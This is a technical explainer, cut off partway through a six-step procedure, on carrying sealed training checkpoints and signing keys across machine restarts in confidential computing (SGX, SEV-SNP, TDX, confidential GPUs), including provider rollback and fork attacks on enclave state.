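# Carrying Sealed Training State and Signing Keys Across Restarts in Confidential Computing

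## What must a confidential training job carry from one machine to the next?

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's computer while keeping that computer's operator out of the program's memory. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a computer whose memory the processor protects from the operator, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Companies use TEEs in the cloud for data that they cannot show to the cloud provider. In AI, the data may be a model's weights, users' prompts or the records used to train the model.

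Training fits this arrangement less easily than answering prompts does. A training job can run for days or weeks, builds up state that its owner must not lose, and often has to change machines because providers reclaim them or hosts break down or need maintenance. The job then has to resume elsewhere from saved state, but the protection ties some of its keys to the machine it left. The run is also harder for an outsider to check afterwards, because signatures from before and after the interruption may come from different keys on different hardware.

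### One job, two machines

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on customer records in a rented TEE with one GPU. The job starts on machine A. On the third day the provider takes A back, and the job resumes on machine B.

The company can choose between two kinds of processor TEE. An enclave protects part of one process, as in Intel SGX. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that an enclave has the narrowest boundary, while a confidential VM can hold an entire existing service but requires its owner to trust more code. A training job needs drivers, libraries and a large framework, so the company picks a confidential VM. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the boundary to the GPU's own memory.

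When machine A starts the VM, the processor hashes the code and settings that it loads. This hash, called the measurement, serves as the VM's identity. The company then remotely requests an attestation report, which states the measurement and the platform version. The platform signs the report with its hardware attestation key, which chains back to the manufacturer. The workload can also add a few bytes of its own to the report, normally the hash of a newly created public key, so that a remote party can confirm that the key belongs to this TEE. If the report answers a fresh challenge and shows the expected measurement, the company sends the VM its secrets over an encrypted channel. The GPU also produces a report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the attestation chain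 validates.

The processor protects the VM's memory, but that memory is lost when the VM stops, so the job must save anything it needs to storage that the provider controls. At intervals, it writes an encrypted checkpoint containing the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. Sealing is encryption under a key that only a given TEE identity can obtain. If the processor derives that key from a secret inside its own chip, another machine will derive a different key, even if it runs identical software.

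A segment is one uninterrupted stretch of training between a start and the next stop. The example has two, one on each machine.

### What the job holds

The job must carry the optimizer's state as well as the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning also keeps the optimizer's running estimates of each gradient's mean and variance. The widely used Adam optimizer stores both estimates for every weight it trains. Without them, machine B could continue training, but its weight updates would differ from those machine A would have made.

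Some of the job's other possessions have to reach B, and some have no use there or cannot leave A at all.

| What the job holds on A | Purpose | What happens on B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer state, data position | Resuming at the same step | Must move, inside the checkpoint |
| Training random-generator state | Repeating random choices such as data order | Must move if the run is to be reproducible |
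| Checkpoint encryption key | Reading the last checkpoint | Must reach B; later checkpoints can use a new key |
| Workload signing key | Signing logs and checkpoints | May move, or B makes a new one |
| TLS keys | Encrypted connections to storage and to the owner | B makes new ones |
| Step and checkpoint numbers | Keeping the record in order | Must move |
| Hardware monotonic counter (a protected number that can only increase) | Recognising outdated state | Cannot move |
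| Cryptographic random-generator state | Making keys and one-time values | B starts afresh |
| CPU–GPU session keys | Encrypting traffic between VM and GPU | Cannot move; B negotiates new ones |
| Hardware attestation key | Signing attestation reports | Cannot move |

The job should carry over the state of the random-number generator that shuffles the training data, so that B continues exactly where A stopped, but not the state of the generator that makes keys. If B inherited that state, both machines could produce the same "random" values, and AES-GCM, the cipher that NVIDIA uses for GPU traffic, becomes seriously insecure when a sender uses a one-time value twice under one key.

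TLS keys are easy to replace because their connections end when machine A stops. If the storage server or the company identifies the job by its certificate, machine B has to present a new certificate and its own attestation report.

Using a new workload signing key on B does not harm the training. A's signatures stay valid under A's public key, and B signs with its own key from then on. However, an outsider now sees two keys and needs a reason to attribute both to one run. Carrying A's key over to B avoids this problem, but anyone who steals the key from either machine can then sign for the whole run.

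The hardware attestation key must stay in its processor, because if it could leave, its signature would no longer show that a report came from a genuine processor. So only the workload's own keys can travel, and the outsider will always hold reports from A and B signed with different hardware keys. The measurement shows that A and B loaded the same software, but it can't show that they ran the same job, because two unrelated jobs started from one VM image also have the same measurement.

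### Three requirements

Moving the job properly means meeting three requirements, and a method can easily meet one while failing another.

Availability means that B can read the state. If the only copy of the checkpoint key was on A, the company loses three days of GPU time that it still has to pay for. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the state, including a provider who holds the encrypted file, runs the network and chooses which machine will be B.

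Continuity is the requirement that encryption does not address. It means that the state is the latest and that the job uses it only once. In a rollback, the provider gives B the checkpoint from the first day, which is genuine and decrypts correctly. In a fork, the provider starts both B and a machine C from the newest checkpoint, and each appears to be the only successor. A dishonest operator might use a rollback to drop two days of training from the record, or a fork to train a second model without recording it.

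The requirements also conflict with each other. Spare copies of the checkpoint key improve availability but give attackers more chances to steal it. Allowing each checkpoint to start only one successor protects continuity, but if B crashes just after claiming the checkpoint, this rule may block a legitimate replacement.

### Why the job restarts instead of migrating

Much of this trouble would disappear if the running VM could move to another machine. In a live migration, the host copies the VM's memory to the new machine while the workload keeps running, then briefly pauses the VM to send the last changes, and the VM continues on the new machine. The keys move with the rest of the memory, so nothing has to be restored from disk. Live migration is routine for ordinary cloud VMs but harder for confidential ones, because the host that would copy the memory must not be able to read it.

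As of 2026, only two families of Google Cloud confidential VM can migrate live, N2D and C3D, and only with AMD SEV, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. SEV is the older AMD technology, which encrypts memory but lacks the integrity protection that SEV-SNP added. Live migration became generally available on N2D in February 2024 and on C3D in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *release notes*. Google Cloud says the hardware keeps memory pages encrypted throughout the transfer. Every other type of confidential VM must use the maintenance setting TERMINATE, so Google stops the VM for host maintenance and restarts it afterwards. The notice in the last column comes from Google Cloud and applies to VMs that cannot migrate.

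| Google Cloud machine type | Technology | Live migration | Notice of scheduled maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2D | AMD SEV | Yes | Not listed |
| N2D | AMD SEV-SNP | No | 1 hour |
| C3D | AMD SEV | Yes, with a suitable system image | 7 days where the VM cannot migrate |
| C2D | AMD SEV | No | None |
| C4D | AMD SEV | No | Not listed |
| C3 | Intel TDX | No | 7 days |
| C4 (preview) | Intel TDX | No | Not listed |
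| A3 High, one H100 GPU | Intel TDX | No | Not listed |
| G4, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | AMD SEV | No | Not listed |

An hour's notice is enough to save a last checkpoint of a small model. Emergency maintenance can come with less warning or none, and with none, the job loses the work done since its previous checkpoint.

Google Cloud advises customers to copy work in progress to a storage bucket before the VM stops, or to keep it on a second disk, and to fetch it after the restart. This preserves the data but not a key that the old processor derived for itself, and the VM may well restart on a different processor. Customers who rent a whole physical server can ask Google to restart the VM on the same one, but this kind of rental isn't available for TDX machines.

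Google Cloud offers the example's GPU, the confidential H100, only on terms that let it interrupt the job. *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two options. A "spot" machine uses spare capacity that Google can take back. With "flex-start", the customer sets a run time of up to 604,800 seconds (seven days), and Google deletes the machine when the time is up. A ten-day job on flex-start therefore has at least two segments, even if nothing goes wrong. The newer G4 machine is also available on demand.

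An April 2026 version of Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* lists live migration among the features that confidential VMs lack, but Microsoft then unveiled Confidential Live Migration at its Build conference. Schwiger (2026), in *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud*, reports that about 20 engineers at Intel Israel developed it on top of TDX. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes the steps. Azure checks that the VM is suitable and that the target host meets the security policy, and the two sides set up a channel by authenticated key exchange. Memory and execution state are then transferred while the system tracks changes. The VM pauses briefly while the remaining state is transferred, then makes a one-way switch to the target host. Live migration still seems to be unavailable on Azure's AMD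 machines, since Microsoft's *ecasv6 series* page lists it as unsupported.

Amazon offers confidential VMs as well, but whether it can live-migrate them is unclear, and a job there should plan for restarts.

A VM with a confidential GPU attached is a worse candidate for migration than any of these. Google marks both of its GPU types as unable to migrate, and Petri describes the transfer of a VM's memory and execution state without mentioning a GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, explain that the GPU cannot expose its protected memory region to the host, so a host that copies the VM's memory still misses the weights and optimizer state on the GPU. The session keys between the VM and GPU are also specific to that pair. Migration would need a GPU that can export its state in encrypted form and a second GPU that can import it. Until a provider offers that, the fine-tuning job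 has to move by saving a checkpoint and restoring from it.

### How many GPUs can share the protection

The example uses one GPU because Google's two confidential GPU machine types have one GPU each, and Google Cloud does not support joining them into clusters, although the hardware allows larger configurations.

On the Hopper generation (H100, H200), the multi-GPU option is Protected PCIe. It gives one customer all the GPUs in a server and treats the NVLink connections between them as private, so traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this works only in a fixed eight-GPU configuration and assumes that nobody taps the links.

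The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic and can divide a server's GPUs into partitions. Yin and Wang, engineers at Phala, tested an eight-GPU B300 machine and found 15 permitted partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Two GPUs in one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s. Software faults prevented Yin and Wang from computing on four or eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid have since trained on all eight GPUs of a B200 server in confidential mode.

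The evidence does not cover NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, the program that runs on the host, sets up partitions and routes the NVLink traffic. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can attest the VM and each GPU but cannot check which version of Fabric Manager ran or where it routed the data. If the job moves to machine B, it depends on a second unattested Fabric Manager.

Support is still weaker for jobs that span more than one server. Large training clusters normally let the network card read GPU memory directly (GPUDirect RDMA), but confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to its GPU, with encryption on the way. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but did not measure it. A coming standard, TDISP, would let a confidential VM accept GPUs and network cards as trusted devices, removing the detour on hardware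 that supports it. These studies have not tested anything close to training runs on thousands of GPUs.

### What the protection costs

Published overheads for confidential multi-GPU training range from about 10% to more than fortyfold, and the reasons for this variation matter when planning a run.

The high figures come from Lee and colleagues, who studied data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and averages its gradients (proposed corrections to the weights) with those of the other GPUs. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that supported this in a single confidential VM, so they emulated it with their own GPU code for encryption and authentication. On a single GPU, they could compare the emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode. The running times agreed to within 16% for image models and to about 1.3% on average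 for the language models BERT and GPT-2.

The GPUs average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, and one round of this takes 2(n − 1) steps for n GPUs. In each step, a GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece, so each GPU performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per round. The training software splits the gradients into k batches and runs a round for each, which brings the total to 4k(n − 1) operations per GPU in each training iteration. With four GPUs, that is 60 operations for the image model ResNet-50, where k is 5, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, where k is 142.

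On four GPUs, an iteration took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Larger batches of gradients reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two. GPT-2 XL was also an unfavorable test, because only one training example fitted on each GPU at a time, so there was little computation relative to communication. When Lee and colleagues split the model's parameters across two GPUs instead of copying them, the overhead was 21%.

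Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured real hardware with NVLink encryption switched on. They ran each job twice on the same eight-B200 server, with and without confidential mode:

| Model and number format | Normal step | Confidential step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, bf16 (16-bit) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, FP8 (8-bit) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
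| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Their headline range of 10 to 13% overhead excludes the FP8 run. They attribute all of the overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs; the arithmetic runs at normal speed. They split each model across the GPUs, so this does not repeat the 2025 experiment, and nobody seems to have run plain data-parallel training on Blackwell in confidential mode. Still, encryption slowed collective exchanges between GPUs by only about 10% in their tests, which makes an eightfold slowdown on this hardware hard to believe, though very small messages had roughly four times the delay.

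Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to run complete fine-tuning jobs inside TEEs, because large models don't fit in the protected memory and TEE support varies between accelerators. Their system, AFTune, trains on ordinary hardware, records hashes of the intermediate states and later recomputes a random sample of blocks inside a TEE. The B200 measurements are a fairly good answer to the memory argument for a model that fits on one Blackwell server, but the argument still has force for a run spread over many servers. AFTune also lets the provider see everything during training, which the company in the example wanted to prevent.

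These step times do not include the time needed to restart a job. Everything the job reloads must cross the encrypted path between VM and GPU. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model of 59 GiB onto one B300 in 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for confidential mode. A training checkpoint is larger than a model loaded for inference. With Adam and common number formats, it needs about 14 bytes per weight, or about 570 GB for a 41-billion-parameter model. At the roughly 10 GB/s per GPU that Asad and Grunseid measured for large transfers, eight GPUs working in parallel could load that checkpoint in about seven seconds, though fetching it from cloud storage would probably take longer. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of the confidential VM, so the total restart time remains unmeasured.

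## Why can another machine not open sealed data?

A processor doesn't keep a stored sealing key for each program. It recomputes the key on request, from a secret and from facts about the software that asks:

sealing key = KDF(root secret, software identity, security versions, other settings)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function whose output changes completely if any input changes. After a reboot, the same software can repeat its request and get the same key, but on machine B the root secret is normally different, so the same request produces a different key.

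Sealing keys are separate from the keys that encrypt a TEE's memory. AMD's on-chip security processor generates a new random memory key for every VM, even when two VMs boot identical images (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). That key is lost when the VM ends, so it can't be used for storage.

Platforms differ in which root secrets they offer and which other facts they use to derive the sealing key. These differences determine whether a checkpoint can still be opened after a reboot, a firmware update, a bug fix or a change of machine.

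### SGX: the exact program or its developer

*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and colleagues at Intel, describes the two identities that SGX gives every enclave. While the host loads an enclave, the processor logs the contents, position and security flags of each memory page. The hash of this log, MRENCLAVE, is the enclave's measurement, and changing one byte of code changes it.

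The other identity, MRSIGNER, represents the developer, who signs a certificate containing the expected MRENCLAVE. The processor checks the signature, compares the expected measurement with the one it computed, and then stores a hash of the developer's public key as MRSIGNER. All enclaves signed with the same developer key share this value.

An enclave requests its sealing key with the instruction EGETKEY and chooses which identity the key is based on. A key based on MRENCLAVE is available only to that exact program. If the company finds a bug in its data loader on the second day and rebuilds the enclave, the corrected version has a new MRENCLAVE and can't open the existing checkpoint, even on the same chip. Anati and colleagues recommend this policy for data that nobody should use again after a vulnerability is found, such as a login credential, which a service can revoke and reissue more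 easily than the company can repeat two days of training.

A key based on MRSIGNER lets a later version of the program read the checkpoint. To stop an old, vulnerable version from reading newer data, the developer gives each release a security version, and the processor enforces a one-way rule:

1. Release 1 has security version 1 and seals a checkpoint under the key for version 1.
2. The developer fixes a vulnerability and gives release 2 security version 2.
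3. Release 2 may request the key for version 1 or version 2, so it opens the old checkpoint and seals the next one under version 2.
4. Release 1 may request only version 1, so it cannot open the new checkpoint.

The security version is separate from the product version, so a developer can ship several releases with new features under one security version, and all of them can read each other's data. Raising the security version makes it harder to roll back a training run, though. If release 2 raises it from 1 to 2 and then makes the loss diverge, the company cannot go back to release 1 and continue from the latest checkpoint, because release 1 cannot read data sealed to version 2. It has to build a corrected release with security version 2. It could avoid this by having release 2 seal to version 1 from the start, but it would then give up the protection of the higher version.

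SGX treats the processor's own security version the same way. After a microcode update, an enclave can still request the key for the earlier version, so it should store that version number next to the checkpoint.

Developer-bound sealing also makes the developer's signing key much more sensitive. Anyone who steals the key can sign an enclave that unseals the checkpoint and writes it out unencrypted, if they can run the enclave on the chip that made the seal, as the provider always can.

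Neither policy lets machine B open the data, because both keys also depend on the chip. Even machine A can lose access, because the key derivation includes a value named OwnerEpoch. The platform's owner can change this value to make all data sealed on the machine unreadable, for instance before lending the machine to someone else. Restoring the old value restores access. The owner of a rented machine is the provider, so the customer depends on the provider to keep OwnerEpoch unchanged.

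### SEV-SNP: a choice of roots

A confidential VM on AMD hardware requests a key by sending an encrypted message to the security processor. The host delivers the message but can't read it, and can't alter or replay it undetected. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the request, in which the VM selects a root secret and the information to mix with it. The firmware derives a 256-bit key from these inputs and returns it to the VM.

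| Root secret | Origin | Same key on another host? |
|---|---|---|
| VCEK, the chip key | A secret unique to the chip, combined with the firmware version | No |
| VLEK, the provider key | A seed that AMD keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, combined with the firmware version | Apparently yes, on the same provider's hosts |
| VMRK, the VM root key | A migration agent, which is a separate confidential VM that supplies the secret | Yes, if the agent supplies the same VMRK |

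AMD states that the VCEK is specific to the machine and that the VMRK moves with a migrating VM. For the VLEK, the answer can be inferred from how a host obtains it. The provider asks AMD's key service for a VLEK, naming a firmware version and a chip. The service computes the key material from the provider's seed and the firmware version, then encrypts it so that only the named chip can unwrap it. The VLEK itself therefore doesn't depend on the chip. Two hosts of one provider with the same firmware version should hold the same VLEK, and a VM that repeats its request on the second host should get the same sealing key. A company should test this inference before relying on it for a long training run.

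The VLEK also signs attestation reports. If A and B both use it, their reports may be signed with the same key, whereas each machine usually signs with its own.

A break-in exposes more data when hosts share a root. Extracting one chip's VCEK secret exposes data sealed on that chip, whereas a stolen VLEK would put at risk data sealed on any of the provider's hosts at that version. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have already extracted the root attestation seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors by chaining firmware vulnerabilities.

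If a VM requests a sealing key without specifying which of the two attestation keys to derive it from, the firmware uses the VLEK where the provider has installed one and the VCEK elsewhere. So a VM could seal a checkpoint with a key derived from the VCEK, reboot after the provider has installed a VLEK, and get a different key from an identical request. The VM can avoid this by naming the root key in its request.

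### Facts that SEV-SNP mixes in

SGX always includes the program's or the developer's identity. SEV-SNP leaves more to the VM:

| Always included | Included if the VM asks |
|---|---|
| Chosen root secret | Launch measurement |
| Privilege level inside the VM | Firmware version |
| Host data, a value the host sets at launch | Security version of the VM's software |
| Owner's public key, if the owner supplied one | Family and image identifiers |
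| The list of optional fields selected | Guest policy, such as whether debugging is allowed |

The launch measurement is optional, and leaving it out can be dangerous. If the company supplies no public key and selects no optional fields, the key depends only on the root, the privilege level and the host data. The provider could then start a different VM on the same machine with the same host data, request the same key and decrypt the checkpoint.

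Including the measurement prevents this and gives AMD's equivalent of MRENCLAVE sealing. The company can instead rely on its public key, as with MRSIGNER, by signing an identity block that states the VM's expected measurement and policy. The firmware checks the signature and compares the block with what the host launched. A provider therefore cannot launch its own VM under the company's key without the company's signature. If the image needs a fix, the company can sign a corrected one and keep access to its checkpoints.

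The measurement covers the data that the host loads into memory at launch. It doesn't cover a training script that the VM later reads from disk, unless the measured data includes something that verifies the script, such as a hash of the disk. Without such a check, the VM may still be able to unseal the data after the script changes. This would let the company update the script without losing access to the data, but it would also let an attacker who can change the script gain access.

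Firmware updates follow a one-way rule like the one in SGX. A VM can request a key for any firmware version up to the one the host has committed to, so updated firmware can reproduce older keys. AMD lets a host install new firmware provisionally while VMs are running, and return to the previous version before committing. Until the host commits, the firmware will not derive keys for the new version, so undoing the update doesn't leave a checkpoint sealed under a key that the old firmware can't derive. A VM that leaves the firmware version out of its request may get a different key after an update, because the VCEK and VLEK depend on that version.

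The host can also withhold the key. It can disable the VCEK for one VM at launch, or set a machine-wide flag that blocks all keys derived from the VCEK. Changing the host data has a similar effect, because the VM then gets a different key. None of this lets the provider read anything, but a reboot on the same chip recovers the checkpoint only if the provider cooperates. As Asad and colleagues point out, the design does not promise availability.

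### TDX: a sealing key for one platform

TDX relies on the TDX module, Intel software that manages confidential VMs on the host. Intel (2026) specifies a function, TDG.MR.KEY.GET, that a VM can call to request a persistent sealing key. Intel's documentation page lists this May 2026 edition of the specification as the current baseline. The function is optional, so a VM has to check whether the module on its host supports it.

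Where it exists, the sealing key works only on the platform that derived it. Intel states that a VM requesting the key after migration will not get the one it got before. After a live migration, a training job would therefore keep running with its memory intact but could not reopen files it had sealed earlier, unless it still held the old key in memory. The host normally decides at launch whether a VM may use these keys, but a VM whose software can handle the consequences of migration can enable them itself.

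An April 2026 draft of the companion interface specification, also from Intel (2026), lists what the VM can include. It may choose the measurement of its initial contents (MRTD), the owner and configuration values set at launch, and the run-time measurement registers. These registers start at zero, and the VM updates them as it boots:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here ‖ joins two values end to end. Because each value depends on everything before it, a VM that includes a register must request its key at the same point in every boot. A new kernel or a different boot order changes the register and therefore the key.

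The draft also supports developer-bound sealing. The developer signs a structure containing reference measurements, a product identifier and a security version. The running VM presents this structure to the module, which can then record the signer and version as part of the VM's identity. A sealing request may include the signer and omit the measurements, so a later image from the same developer can obtain the key. This requires another optional module feature.

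The request also includes the security versions of the processor, the TDX module and the VM's own software. Intel says a VM with compatible measurements, configuration and versions can read the sealed data, which suggests that newer versions can open data sealed under older ones, as in SGX. A job should store the versions it used with each checkpoint, particularly because the host can update the TDX module while the VM is running.

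### Virtual TPMs: portable state that needs its own key

Many operating systems seal their disk keys with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which on an ordinary computer is a small security chip. The TPM derives its main keys from secret seeds it stores, and it can withhold a secret unless the machine booted with the expected measurements. Cloud VMs have no TPM chip of their own, so software emulates one.

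The persistent state of a virtual TPM consists mainly of those seeds, the TPM's monotonic counters, and any keys and small data items the VM has stored. All of this fits in a file that, unlike a chip secret, can be moved with the VM to machine B. The virtual TPM can then unseal a checkpoint key there that it sealed earlier.

If the host runs the virtual TPM, the provider's software holds the seeds and could unseal the checkpoint key, so encrypting the TPM's state file protects it from other people but not from the provider. The virtual TPM can instead run inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, where the host can't read the seeds. The TPM's software then needs a key to encrypt its state before storing it. If it derives that key from the chip, the state can't move to another machine, but if the key comes from outside, somebody has to check the new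 VM and deliver the key before the TPM can start.

An ephemeral virtual TPM avoids the problem by storing nothing. It generates new seeds at every boot and can put a hash of its new public key in the VM's attestation report, which has room for 512 bits of such data on SEV-SNP. A remote party can then use the TPM to check the boot process. But anything the VM seals with this TPM becomes unreadable at the next restart, so the training job can use the TPM to prove what the VM booted but must get its checkpoint key from somewhere else.

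Encrypting stored TPM state doesn't prevent a rollback either. The TPM's monotonic counters are in the same file, so they revert with everything else and can't be used to detect the rollback. Detecting it would require a counter outside the file. SGX sealing has the same gap. Anati and colleagues treat replay protection as something an enclave must add with another service, such as monotonic counters.

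### Which changes break a seal

The table below applies when the job repeats its original key request, including the old version numbers, and the host does not change settings such as OwnerEpoch and the host data. "Changed image" means an image changed in a way that alters the measurement.

| Key choice | Reboot on same host | New host | Firmware update | Changed training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
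| SGX, exact enclave | Opens | Fails | Opens | Fails |
| SGX, developer | Opens | Fails | Opens | Opens if the security version is not lower |
| SEV-SNP, chip key and measurement | Opens | Fails | Opens | Fails |
| SEV-SNP, chip key and owner's public key | Opens | Fails | Opens | Opens if the owner signs the new image |
| SEV-SNP, provider key and measurement | Opens | Should open at the same provider if the firmware is new enough | Opens | Fails |
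| SEV-SNP, provider key and owner's public key | Opens | Should open at the same provider if the firmware is new enough | Opens | Opens if the owner signs the new image |
| SEV-SNP, VMRK and measurement | Opens if the agent supplies the same VMRK | Opens if the agent supplies the same VMRK | Opens | Fails |
| TDX, measurement | Opens | Fails | Should open | Fails |
| TDX, developer | Opens | Fails | Should open | Should open if the security version is not lower |
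| Virtual TPM with stored state | Opens if the TPM can decrypt its state | Opens if the state and its key reach the new host | Opens unless the state's key depends on the firmware | Depends on the measurements the TPM requires |
| Ephemeral virtual TPM | Fails | Fails | Fails if the VM restarts | Fails |

For the fine-tuning job, the "new host" column matters most, and the company has fewer options there than the table shows. Google Cloud's confidential H100 machine uses TDX, whose sealing key is tied to the platform. Its G4 machine uses SEV, but the key request described above is a feature of SEV-SNP. The company also cannot rely on the "same host" column for TDX, because Google does not let TDX customers request a restart on the same physical server.

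The company can still use chip-bound sealing without making the whole run depend on it. The job encrypts each checkpoint with a random 32-byte key and seals only that key, instead of the hundreds of gigabytes that a large checkpoint may occupy. It can store several protected copies of the key beside a single checkpoint. One copy, sealed to A's chip, allows a quick recovery if the VM restarts there, and an outside key-release service can hold another for B. The checkpoint is only as confidential as the least protected copy of its key.

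## How have researchers moved SGX enclaves between machines?

SGX has no hardware support for migration, so researchers have designed their own methods. The fine-tuning job in the example runs in a confidential VM and could not use these methods directly. But the researchers also found attacks that any method of moving a job has to prevent, and they proposed a sealing key that can be moved between machines.

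### Copying memory that the host cannot read

In an ordinary live migration, the hypervisor copies the memory. *Toward Live Migration of SGX-Enabled Virtual Machines* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2016) explains why this fails for an enclave. The hypervisor can't read the enclave's protected memory. The only existing way to get pages out is to let SGX move them to ordinary memory, which it does when protected memory runs short. But the processor encrypts those pages with a key that never leaves the chip, so machine B can't decrypt them.

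Researchers have proposed adding new instructions to the processor. A "migration enclave" on each host would attest its counterpart and agree on a master secret with it. One new instruction would load this secret into the processor's memory-encryption unit, and others would let the hypervisor export pages from the source machine and import them on the destination under keys derived from the secret. Developers would not have to change their enclaves.

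This was only a concept. In *eMotion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2019) later built a prototype, but on a software emulator of SGX. They assumed the enclave had no sealed data and left rollback and fork attacks to separate detection tools.

### An enclave that copies itself

In 2017, Gu, Hua and colleagues moved enclaves between machines without new hardware (*Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*). Code inside an enclave can read the enclave's memory, so their development kit adds a "control thread" to every enclave to encrypt the memory's contents and write them out.

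The other threads must stay stopped while the control thread copies, but only the operating system can stop them, and the operating system is untrusted. Suppose a worker thread is moving 5,000 from account A to account B. If the operating system falsely reports that this thread has stopped, the control thread may copy account A before the transfer and account B after it, so the money appears in both. In a training enclave, the same attack could produce a copy that combines the weights from one step with the optimizer state from the next.

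The enclave therefore stops its own threads, in a procedure that Gu and colleagues call two-phase checkpointing:

1. The control thread sets a flag in the enclave's memory. Worker threads check the flag when they enter the enclave, and long-running threads also check it after an interrupt. A thread that finds the flag set waits in a loop that changes no memory.
2. Once every worker is either waiting or outside the enclave, the control thread computes a hash of the state, encrypts both under a random migration key and writes out the result.

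Software cannot read the processor's count of the interrupted contexts it has saved for each thread, so the enclave works out this part of the state from a value that the processor returns whenever a thread enters. On B, untrusted software has to repeat the interruptions until the count is right, and the control thread checks the count before the workers resume.

B starts a fresh enclave from the same image. A's control thread attests this enclave, opens an encrypted channel to it, and refuses all other requests. A sends the encrypted state first and the migration key last. If the migration fails before A sends the key, A deletes the key, which makes the exported copy useless. Once A has sent the key, its enclave "self-destroys" by leaving the flag set, so its worker threads wait forever.

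Gu and colleagues designed this step to prevent forks. In their example, a user of a mail server removes Eve from a message's recipients and then sends the message. A dishonest operator with two copies of the server could have one copy confirm the removal while the other sends the message with Eve still among the recipients.

The researchers tested the system on two laptops. A VM with 64 enclaves took 4.7% longer to migrate than one running the same applications without enclaves, and was paused for 3 milliseconds longer. But the enclaves held little data. The main checkpointing test exported 20 KB per enclave, and another went up to 32 MB.

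An enclave's owner takes part when the enclave is saved to disk and resumed later, but not in a live migration. For a save, the enclave gets its encryption key from the owner and must request it again before resuming, so the owner has a log of every resumption. A training job that restarts from a stored checkpoint is a case of saving and resuming.

### What happens when the counters stay behind

The self-destroy flag protects only the copy in memory. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues pointed out in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) that an enclave also relies on its sealed files and monotonic counters, both of which depend on machine A's hardware.

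SGX offers each enclave up to 256 such counters. When the enclave saves its state, it raises a counter by one and writes the new value into the file as a version number. After a restart, it accepts only a file whose version matches the counter. This works on one machine because nobody can lower the counter, but a migration that leaves the counter behind makes a fork possible:

1. The operator starts the enclave on A and tells it to shut down. The enclave creates a counter, raises it to 1 and saves its state as version 1. The operator restarts it from this file.
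2. The operator migrates the enclave to B. It continues there and saves its state against a new counter on B.
3. The operator ends the process left on A and restarts it from the version 1 file. A's counter still reads 1, so the enclave accepts the file and two copies are now running.

The flag may not stop this attack. Alder and colleagues note that the 2017 design doesn't specify whether the flag survives a restart. If it doesn't, step 3 clears it. If it does, the enclave can never move back to A, because a legitimate return looks the same as the attack.

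The rollback attack uses the empty counter on B:

1. The enclave saves version 1 on A, as before.
2. It keeps working on A and saves versions 2, 3 and 4 as A's counter rises.
3. The operator migrates it to B and tells it to shut down. B has no counter for this enclave, so the enclave creates one, raises it to 1 and saves its newest state as version 1.
4. The operator restarts it on B with the old version 1 file from A. The version matches B's counter, and the enclave accepts the outdated state.

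Step 4 works only if B can open a file that the enclave saved on A. Chip-bound sealing prevents this, but the data is lost in the move. The attack becomes possible once the enclave has a portable key or gets its key from an outside service, as the fine-tuning job would. A company that uses either method to keep its data available therefore also has to deal with rollback.

### A portable sealing key and counters that move

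Alder and colleagues expect developers to make the enclave save anything important to storage. They move what the enclave needs to open and check those files, rather than copying its memory. This is closer to a training job's checkpoint and restart than live migration is.

The design puts a migration enclave on each host, in a management VM that never moves, and a small library inside each enclave that may need to migrate. The library generates a random 128-bit "migration sealing key" and encrypts all the enclave's files with it. Only this key is sealed to the chip. When the enclave moves, the library on the destination machine seals the key to that machine's chip, and the files can stay encrypted as they are, whatever their size.

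Counters are harder to move, because SGX limits how quickly an enclave can increase them. Counting up from zero on B to the old value could take a long time, so the library stores the difference as an offset:

effective counter = hardware counter + offset

If the enclave leaves A with an effective counter of 40, it starts a new hardware counter at 0 on B and sets the offset to 40. The next save then gets version 41.

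A move has six steps:

1. The application tells the library that it is about to migrate, and the library blocks further work in the enclave.
2. The library deletes the enclave's hardware counters on A and waits for confirmation that they are gone.
3. It sends the portable key and the effective counter values to A's migration enclave.
4. The migration enclaves on A and B attest each other and check that both machines belong to the same cloud provider.
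5. B's migration enclave passes the package only to an enclave with exactly the same measurement as the one on A. If that enclave has not started yet, the package waits.
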